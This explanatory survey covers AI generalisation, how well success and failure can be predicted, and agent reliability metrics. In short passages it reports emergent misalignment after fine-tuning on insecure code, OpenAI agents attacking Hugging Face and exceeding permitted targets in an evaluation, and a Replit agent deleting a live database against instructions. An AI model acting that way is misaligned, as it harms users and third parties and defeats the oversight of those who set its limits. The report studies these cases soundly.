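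Researchers then disputed whether CLIP's robustness came from the captions, the amount of data or the variety of data. Before CLIP, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) had found that more varied data was the only remedy that worked across several natural shifts. Some models with 100 times as much training data gained nothing. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) concluded that variety also explains CLIP's robustness. Training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out quantity as the cause. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) adds evidence against captions as the cause. With equally large and varied data, accurate models trained on captions were less robust than accurate ordinary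 classifiers.

Variety, however, might help either by teaching a model features that work anywhere or simply by exposing it to the kind of picture used in the test. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the test images, and the models lost little accuracy. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that a CLIP model trained only on natural photographs did much worse on sketches and other artistic renderings, coming close to ordinary ImageNet models in effective robustness. The two results are compatible if CLIP needs to train on many sketches to recognise a new one, but doesn't need any that closely resemble it.

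Radford and colleagues had found a similar limit themselves. CLIP correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection, fewer than a very simple classifier working directly on the pixels. They found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They concluded that CLIP largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training on so much data that few inputs are unfamiliar, and called it "a naive assumption" that the training data would cover every input.

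### Tasks built to be new

CLIP is an old model now, and its successors can do far more than label pictures. The best evidence that they can handle novelty comes from tasks invented to test this. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and similarities to existing video games. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level on their first encounter.

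For each level a model completes, its score is roughly

(actions a good human player needed / actions the model needed)²

so a model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

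By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. With another harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

The difference is in what the model retains. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work on a game. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.6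 Sol.

Better memory is different from help with a particular game. Early in the project, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses around three of the public games. One of these raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but left it at 0.0% on a third. The Provider Adapter's features are useful for any long task, so 99.9% is a fair measure of Astra with a fuller memory, but 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol used the Standard harness.

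The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, argues in its paper that models remain limited to the kinds of task they trained on and adapt poorly to others. The paper was written when the best score was below 1%, and Astra's result has since made the strong form of that claim outdated, at least for games like these.

A narrower remaining objection is that the tasks may be less new to the models than they look. The Foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt did not name the puzzles or the colours, but the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as the puzzles do. The Foundation infers that ARC data was well represented in the model's training data. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning,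 repeating the process millions of times. This can work even if the training data contains no test puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 partly protects against training for the test, because only 25 of its 135 games are public and the 110 private ones are deliberately unlike them. But a high score can't show whether a developer trained on many invented games, or how much that would have helped.

### Which distribution?

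The training distribution of a heart-disease model is the patients of a particular hospital. However, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data has become blurry for models trained on much of the web.

It is hard to check whether test data lies outside a model's training data. Radford and colleagues searched for overlaps between CLIP's training images and 35 test datasets. They found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, but they could not verify how many duplicates the search had missed among 400 million images. More fundamentally, a search for copies needs a definition of similarity. An ARC puzzle may be a new picture in a familiar format, and the problem it poses may be only partly new. Web text also covers so many subjects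 that almost any request resembles something in it. Calling a request "outside" the data therefore requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off, and reasonable people could choose different ones.

Shaheen and Mendelson make the question answerable by using a narrower reference, the intended scope of a deployed system, much as safety engineers use an operational design domain. A request for a soup recipe is out of scope for a bank's assistant, even though the underlying model has seen thousands of recipes.

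To judge whether a model will handle an input safely, the most useful data to compare the input with may be the data that taught the model how to behave. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The examples used in this training cover far less ground than the web does. Suppose a model learned both chemistry and a minor language from web pages, but every example that taught it to refuse dangerous chemistry questions was in English. If someone asked a dangerous chemistry question in the minor language, the model might understand it and answer instead of refusing.

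How far the caution applies depends partly on the training method. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which the full procedure generalised better to new inputs than imitation alone, especially when the shift was large. Underspecification can also arise during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset). Yang and colleagues cite work showing that models with the same loss after fine-tuning can behave very differently in use.

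### When training spreads too far

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that bad behaviour can spread too much, whereas the chemistry example shows good behaviour spreading too little. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they started with language models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

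Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so further training on code is not enough. Insecure code did not produce it either when the conversation presented the code as educational, so the effect also depends on the context in which the assistant supplies the flawed code. Such code helps a user who wants to learn about security flaws, but it could harm one who just wants working code. One explanation is that the model learns a general tendency to act against the user, which then affects its answers on other subjects.

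*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training and uncovers harmful behaviour that was already there. The controls don't exclude this, but harmless examples didn't cause the erosion, so it must depend on what the fine-tuning examples imply. On either explanation, a developer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow job needs to recheck its behaviour on everything else.

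The questions that led to harmful answers were also ordinary. The change was in the model, so a detector that looked only for unfamiliar questions could have missed it.

A high score on new tasks would also not show whether a model stays within its permissions. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it needs. Every move the game accepts is allowed, so a model cannot win by doing something it shouldn't. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI separately gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%.

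Astra therefore improved on both counts, but neither result could have been inferred from the other. The 0% comes from a test the developer designed around an incident it already knew about. It is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in situations like that incident, but much weaker evidence about its behavior in situations nobody has thought to test.

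## Can people predict where a system will succeed or fail?

A system that fails on some inputs can still be useful to people who know in advance which inputs those are. They can't learn this from an average score. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition, but someone using only that figure to predict its success would give the easiest question the same chance as the hardest.

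In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2023) argue that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. (A version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, and Lexin Zhou is also the first author of the two studies of language models described below.) They imagine six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, another as fog thickens, and two are affected by both. The other two fail in no simple pattern.

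Suppose the first car completes every trip on the straightest 62.5% of roads and fails on all the others. Its owner can avoid every failure by leaving it at home when the route is winding. If a car's failures follow no pattern, its owner can leave it at home just as often, but 37.5% of the remaining trips will still fail.

A predictable system can still be useless, like a car that never starts. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for the best trade-off between how well a system works and how well someone can predict when it will work.

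### What there is to predict

Zhou and colleagues call the outcome to be predicted a *validity indicator*, which can be any measurable result that matters to the people involved, such as a correct answer or a safe arrival. Their examples differ in who wants the prediction and what information they have.

| Who wants to know | What they can use | What they want to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers in a self-driving car | Route, weather, traffic, the car's condition | Whether they will arrive safely |
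| A team using language models to tidy data | Features of the text, facts about each model | Whether the output will be correct |
| A company releasing a chatbot | The user's request, safety scores of past answers to similar requests | Whether the answer will break its safety rules |
| Students using a chatbot for homework | The question, the chatbot's record on similar ones | Whether they can rely on the answer |
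| A company planning a larger model | Computing power, amount of data, model size | How well the finished model will perform |

None of these people needs to know every step the system will take, and often they wouldn't want to. A customer who asks for an original marketing speech can't predict its words, and would have little use for the system if they could. But they can ask whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy the product.

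People can predict from experience where a system will succeed or fail, or they can train an *assessor*, a separate model that predicts whether the system will succeed on a particular task. An assessor can make its prediction before the system runs, whereas the system must run to produce its own confidence estimate.

Zhou and colleagues propose using such estimates to decide when not to use a system. The rule is to refuse a task if

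P(harm | what is known about the task) > t

where t is the highest probability of harm that the people responsible will accept. If t is 1%, and the estimated chance of an accident is 0.2% on a clear day and 3% on a foggy mountain road, the car makes the first trip but not the second.

The rule depends on good estimates near the threshold, and these become harder to check as the threshold falls. If people will accept only one accident in 10,000 trips, they need records of tens of thousands of comparable trips to check an estimate at that level.

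### Predicting a system smarter than its users

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that it is impossible in principle to precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than any person, even for someone who knows its final goals.

His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of such a system, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. But the system is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

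Even if every step is sound, the proof shows only that people will fail to predict some decisions, and it doesn't show which. A chess program can be far better than any person and still make a move that a beginner could predict, such as recapturing a queen.

It is also doubtful that predicting a system's decisions requires being as smart as the system. Someone could run a copy of the program on another computer and read off its next decision without being able to work it out themselves. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict a program's complex behaviour without running it, but that doesn't rule out this method, which does run the program. Running a copy is little help, though, to someone who wants a warning before a dangerous system runs at all.

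The main reply is that safety requires predicting outcomes or limits, not every action. Yampolskiy's own examples support this. The developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, couldn't predict each move, but they could predict that it would try to win. He also quotes contributors to Arbital, an online reference site, who describe becoming less confident about a very intelligent program's exact actions and more confident about the final result. Michael Nielsen, whom he also quotes, argues that the laws of physics still let people rule out some futures.

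This reply works in chess because only the result matters and every legal move is harmless. Elsewhere, how a system reaches its goal matters too. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A useful prediction about a delivery robot must therefore cover whether it will hurt anyone or break anything on the way, as well as whether it will bring the parcel.

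Predicting whether a robot will cause any of a list of bad outcomes requires much less than predicting its movements. It becomes harder if the system can cause harm in ways nobody would recognise beforehand, because nobody knows what to put on the list. In that case, limits on what the system can do are more useful. For example, a program that has no access to a bank account and can't gain it can't empty the account, whatever its plan is.

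The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance and concludes that people can still aim for safer AI, though never for 100% safe AI. Zhou and colleagues also seek probabilities rather than guarantees, and researchers have to measure how good those probabilities are.

### Easy questions that large models get wrong

People usually predict one another's success by judging how hard a task is. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add two four-digit numbers. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this reasoning works for language models.

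They used 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. Some were raw models, and developers had trained others further to follow instructions or respond to human feedback. The models did five kinds of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams
- naming the largest city within a certain distance of another
- answering science questions
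- transforming information, for example by reordering a list of drugs

The researchers put each question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They chose a measure of difficulty for each kind of task, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, which represents how often people expect an average person to fail.

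The models gave fewer correct answers to questions that people judged harder, so human judgements of difficulty are informative. But users could count on the models at almost no level of difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct answers even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

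The wording of a prompt also affected whether models answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails at "Add 3913 and 92", then gets the answer right when the user types the same sum with a plus sign. The models with further training were generally less sensitive to wording, but it still made some difference at every level of difficulty.

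Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from *avoidant* ones, in which the model declined, evaded the question or produced text that wasn't an answer. The more heavily trained models gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones, but also more wrong ones. To see how this can happen, take an invented pair of models answering 100 questions each:

| | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all failures |
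|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Later model | 60 | 5 | 35 | 88% |

The later model is twice as accurate, but its user has to catch 35 wrong answers instead of 20. In the real results, the models also didn't reliably avoid harder questions more often, even though they were more likely to get them wrong.

Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it wasn't a sign of caution. Such a failure is at least easy to notice, unlike many plausible wrong answers. In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. The only tasks on which they rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both simple to check. Most participants weren't experts. A chemist would presumably catch more of the chemistry errors, but many chatbot users aren't experts either.

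The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it left out models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later showed similar failures in OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B in an online collection of examples. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection shows that the failures persisted but not how common they were.

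In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report results for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It answered between 89.0% and 98.9% of the questions correctly on five tests that they rated as uniformly undemanding. Errors on easy questions had become much rarer but had not disappeared. Some of the remaining errors may be marking mistakes, since a check of 100 marked answers found that 98% of the marks were right.

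Newer results suggest that errors on some subjects have become easier to anticipate. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (2026) reports near-perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were mostly in questions that needed probability calculations or involved evolving scientific knowledge. But difficulty can't explain every failure. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

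### Rating tasks on general scales

A single measure of difficulty can mislead because a question may need little reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge. *General scales* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026) therefore describes each question by several demands.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, which are written instructions for rating what a question requires. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. An unusual question is less likely to have appeared in training. A page of ten simple sums gives a model more chances to make a mistake than one sum does, even though no single sum is harder.

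Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated the levels against real populations, and one of their examples fits poorly. They suggest level 4 on the social-understanding scale for a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Most schoolchildren can answer it, but only one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a level-4 question. The ratings can still be useful for prediction if they put questions in roughly the right order.

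Next, a language model applies the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 question-and-rubric pairs, with three people rating each pair, and discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

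The system under study then answers the same questions. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of demand. They count only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure in, say, arithmetic doesn't pass for a lack of scientific knowledge. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the points, which in its simplest form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

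where d is the demand, k is the steepness of the curve and a is the system's *ability*. When d equals a, the probability is one half. An ability of 4 therefore means that the system should get about half of the level-4 questions right, not all of them. The 18 abilities together make up the system's *ability profile*.

The 2025 preprint of the paper gives a small example with four scales:

| Scale | System's ability | Question's demand | Ability minus demand |
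|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The prediction is failure, because the system's second ability is two levels below what the question demands. Spare ability on one scale can't make up for a shortage on another, so it doesn't help that the system's abilities add up to 9 and the question's demands only to 5. With k = 1, the curve for the second scale gives a 12% chance of success. Raising that ability from 2 to 4, or lowering the demand from 4 to 2, would increase the chance to 50%. Unlike a total score, the profile also gives a reason for the expected failure.

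The same comparison works on whole benchmarks. Developers advertise both GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems, as tests of mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in learning and abstraction. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answered 90.5% of the benchmark correctly. On the harder half of OlymMATH, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model answered 13.3% correctly.

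People can make rough predictions by comparing profiles. For more precise predictions, Zhou and colleagues train an assessor for each system. Its inputs are the question's 18 demands and a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess, since a system can get a multiple-choice question right by luck. The assessor is a *random forest*, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3, and then looks up how often the system succeeded on similar questions. The forest learns directly from the system's past successes and failures, so it doesn't need the ability profile.

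### How good the predictions are

The researchers tested the method on 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, using 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They compared their assessor with two others that used the text of the question instead of the ratings. One was a random forest given an average of numerical codes for the words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that they fine-tuned to predict whether the system would get the question right.

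AUROC here measures how well an assessor ranks successes above failures. An assessor can rank well and still give misleading percentages, so the researchers also measured *calibration error*. They sorted predictions into ten bands and calculated the gap between the average predicted chance of success and the actual success rate in each band. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more questions.

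The averages below give more weight to more accurate models. For the second row, the researchers left whole tasks out of the assessors' training data, and for the third row they left out whole benchmarks.

| Questions from | Demand ratings: AUROC | Demand ratings: calibration error | Word codes: AUROC | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
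| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | Larger drop | Larger drop |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned language model's at separating successes from failures, though their predicted chances of success were more accurate. They did better on new material. The wording of a question can act as a shortcut, like the metal token on the chest X-rays, because it reveals which benchmark the question came from and so how often the system succeeds there. That clue doesn't help on a new benchmark, but a demand for level-4 logical reasoning can mean much the same in a law exam as in a mathematics test.

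All of these results are better than relying on average accuracy, which gives every question the same chance of success and so has an AUROC of 0.5. They may still not be good enough for a refusal rule. Suppose a system gets 700 of 1,000 tasks right, its users want to catch 90% of the failures, and the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Failures refused (of 300) | Successes refused (of 700) | Tasks accepted | Failure rate among accepted tasks |
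|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 270 | about 315 | about 415 | about 7% |
| 0.75 | 270 | about 440 | about 290 | about 10% |

At the accuracy found on new benchmarks, users would lose almost two-thirds of the work the system would have done correctly, and about one in ten of the accepted tasks would still fail. That might suit a company that sends refused tasks to a cheaper or slower alternative, but it would not be enough for a system whose failures injure people.

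The assessors also predicted whether an answer would be correct, not whether it would cause harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for safety, but training an assessor to predict harm would require a record of harmful and harmless outcomes. Serious harm is rare, so that record would take much longer to collect.

The successes and failures of a more capable system can be easier to predict, which matters when deciding whether to use it. On familiar tasks, GPT-4o was the most predictable model, with an AUROC of 0.88, while the weakest models scored below 0.80. Yampolskiy suggests as a heuristic that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between a system and whoever is predicting it. These results don't refute him, since his claim is about a system's actions and is strongest for systems smarter than people.

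### When the assessor meets an unfamiliar task

An assessor is itself a trained model, so it can fail outside its own training distribution. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 is an example of the problem assessors are supposed to help with.

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. The 63 tasks cover only some of the possible combinations of demands, and some benchmarks, such as one on chemistry, contain combinations that hardly appear elsewhere. The tasks also include too few very hard questions to show where the best models begin to fail. The researchers expect training data with better coverage to make predictions for new tasks as good as those for familiar ones, but they haven't yet tested this.

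The shortage of hard questions matters most for models that reason at length before answering, which are now in wide use. Their AUROC on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models, according to the 2025 preprint. A random forest also can't extend a trend beyond its training data. The highest rating is 5+, so a question far harder than any in the training set gets the same rating as an ordinary level-5 question, and the forest predicts about the same chance of success for both.

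The ratings can be wrong too. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller language model, agreement with the human consensus fell to 0.74 and the predictions became moderately worse. The human raters also had trouble with questions beyond their expertise. Whatever makes a new task hard to do may therefore make it hard to rate.

The test questions were also tidier than most real requests. To avoid measuring errors in the data, the researchers removed questions that had doubtful answers or ambiguous wording, or that two language models marked differently, which cut the set from 21,996 questions to 16,108. But people often ask chatbots vague questions with no agreed answer.

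Describing a task with 19 numbers makes it easier for engineers to check whether the assessor's training data included questions with similar demands before they trust a prediction. If it didn't, they can reject the prediction or test further. This check can't reveal a demand that the rubrics leave out. The current rubrics don't fully cover navigation, for example, so a task that depends on finding a route could receive ordinary-looking ratings and a confident prediction of success.

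## How consistently do systems behave, and do they know when they are likely to be wrong?

Besides relying on an outside assessor, users can check whether a system gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Both checks matter most for *agents*, systems that act through tools such as web browsers and databases, because their mistakes can do damage directly, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

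In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how industries with dangerous machinery, including aviation, nuclear power and car-making, define reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into measurements for AI agents.

| Dimension | Question | Engineering practice behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task in the same conditions? | Flight-control software must respond identically to identical inputs |
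| Robustness | Does the agent still work when conditions change or a tool fails? | Carmakers test how vehicles respond to failed sensors and bad weather |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Nuclear engineers model thousands of possible failures and estimate the probability of each |
| Safety | How bad are the consequences when the agent fails? | Aviation regulators aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |

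Rabanser and colleagues define "predictability" more narrowly than Zhou and colleagues do, counting only the agent's own confidence and not predictions by users and assessors. They also define "safety" narrowly, to include the harm an agent does while attempting a legitimate task but not deliberate attacks.

### Repeating the same task

Let p be the share of runs in which an agent solves a particular task. The variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from 1:

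consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that solves a task 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 for consistency, and one that solves it half the time scores 0. An agent that solves it 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because it fails as regularly as the first agent succeeds. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku solved 20.5% of the tasks in a customer-service test but scored 0.76 for consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

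Rewarding regular failure distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. The first scores 1 and the second 0.04. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

The chance that an agent succeeds every time also falls with repeated use. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, but an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs. A developer who reports the best of several attempts therefore measures what the agent can do, but a company that handles the same refund request every day needs to know how often all the attempts succeed.

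Two further measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by their mix and the other by their order. If an agent searches, reads and edits in one run, then reads, searches and edits in the next, the mix is identical but the order scores only 0.33, because two of the three steps have to change to match the first run. A fourth measures how much cost and running time vary. The consistency score gives equal weight to results, actions and resources.

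### Calibration and the Brier score

Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's confidence by asking it, after it finishes a task, to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it succeeded. The rating comes too late to prevent a mistake such as a wrong refund, but it could help a person decide which cases to check.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the stated confidence c and the result y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

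Brier score = average of (c − y)²

A lower score is better. The table compares three invented agents that each attempt ten tasks and succeed on seven.

| Agent | Confidence on its 7 successes | Confidence on its 3 failures | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 95% | 30% | 0.125 | 1 | 0.03 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

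Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 70% success and succeeds on 70% of tasks, but its ratings don't help anyone find the three failures. Agent B's percentages are slightly off, yet a user who checks every task rated below 50% will catch all the failures. B gets the better Brier score because the score rewards both calibration and the ability to separate successes from failures.

It also gives an agent no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of success is 70% and the agent states c, its expected score is

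0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c² = (c − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when c is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the task itself, so the Brier score partly depends on accuracy. For an agent like C that claims certainty every time, it depends on nothing else. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 to get their predictability score, and C's predictability is 0.70, exactly its success rate.

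### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months up to mid-2026. The first was GAIA, from which they took 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

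The researchers ran the tasks repeatedly, then again with reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats, such as dates written differently. To score safety, they had GPT-4o check the record of each run for broken rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Averaging the tracker's figures for the five least accurate and five most accurate agents shows where the two groups differ.

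| Score | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability (average of the three scores above) | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose much less than accuracy over time, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

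Predictability accounts for about 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups, but part of that counts accuracy a second time. For example, on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, accuracy on τ-bench rose from 59.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 82.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and predictability rose from 0.60 to 0.83. An agent with the same accuracy that claimed certainty on every task would have had nearly the same predictability scores. The AUROC of the models' confidence, which measures how well it separates successes from failures, rose only from 0.53 to 0.57.

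Other models did improve. On τ-bench, the AUROC of the model's confidence rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, the confidence of some newer models was a worse guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.57, down from 0.77.

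Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Nearly every agent was highly robust to tool failures and changes in data format. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different search. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that agents handle broken tools better than paraphrased instructions. This may be partly because the agents rarely saw a tool fail. The test software made 20% of calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive retries. The agent would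 therefore see an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of overall reliability because an average would hide rare catastrophes. They instead treat safety as a condition an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores. An agent that behaves safely on 99% of tasks and causes a catastrophe on the other 1% scores 0.99 for safety. If four scores were averaged, a rise of 0.01 in consistency would offset the catastrophes' effect on the average.

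Keeping the score separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation on 10% of tasks scores 0.975, which is lower than the catastrophic agent's score. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent also needs the number of severe violations, which Rabanser and colleagues report for τ-bench. Severe violations were rare there, and newer models broke fewer rules overall. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

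### How much the scores can support

The τ-bench results are based on little data. The paper specifies five runs of each task, but the published scores fit three. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks run three times), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (five runs) gives that figure. With three runs, chance inflates the consistency scores. If an agent solves a task half the time, the task should score 0, but all three results will match a quarter of the time, and the average score will be 0.33. GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 for consistency of results and GPT-5.2 scored 0.80, a difference equivalent to one task out of 26.

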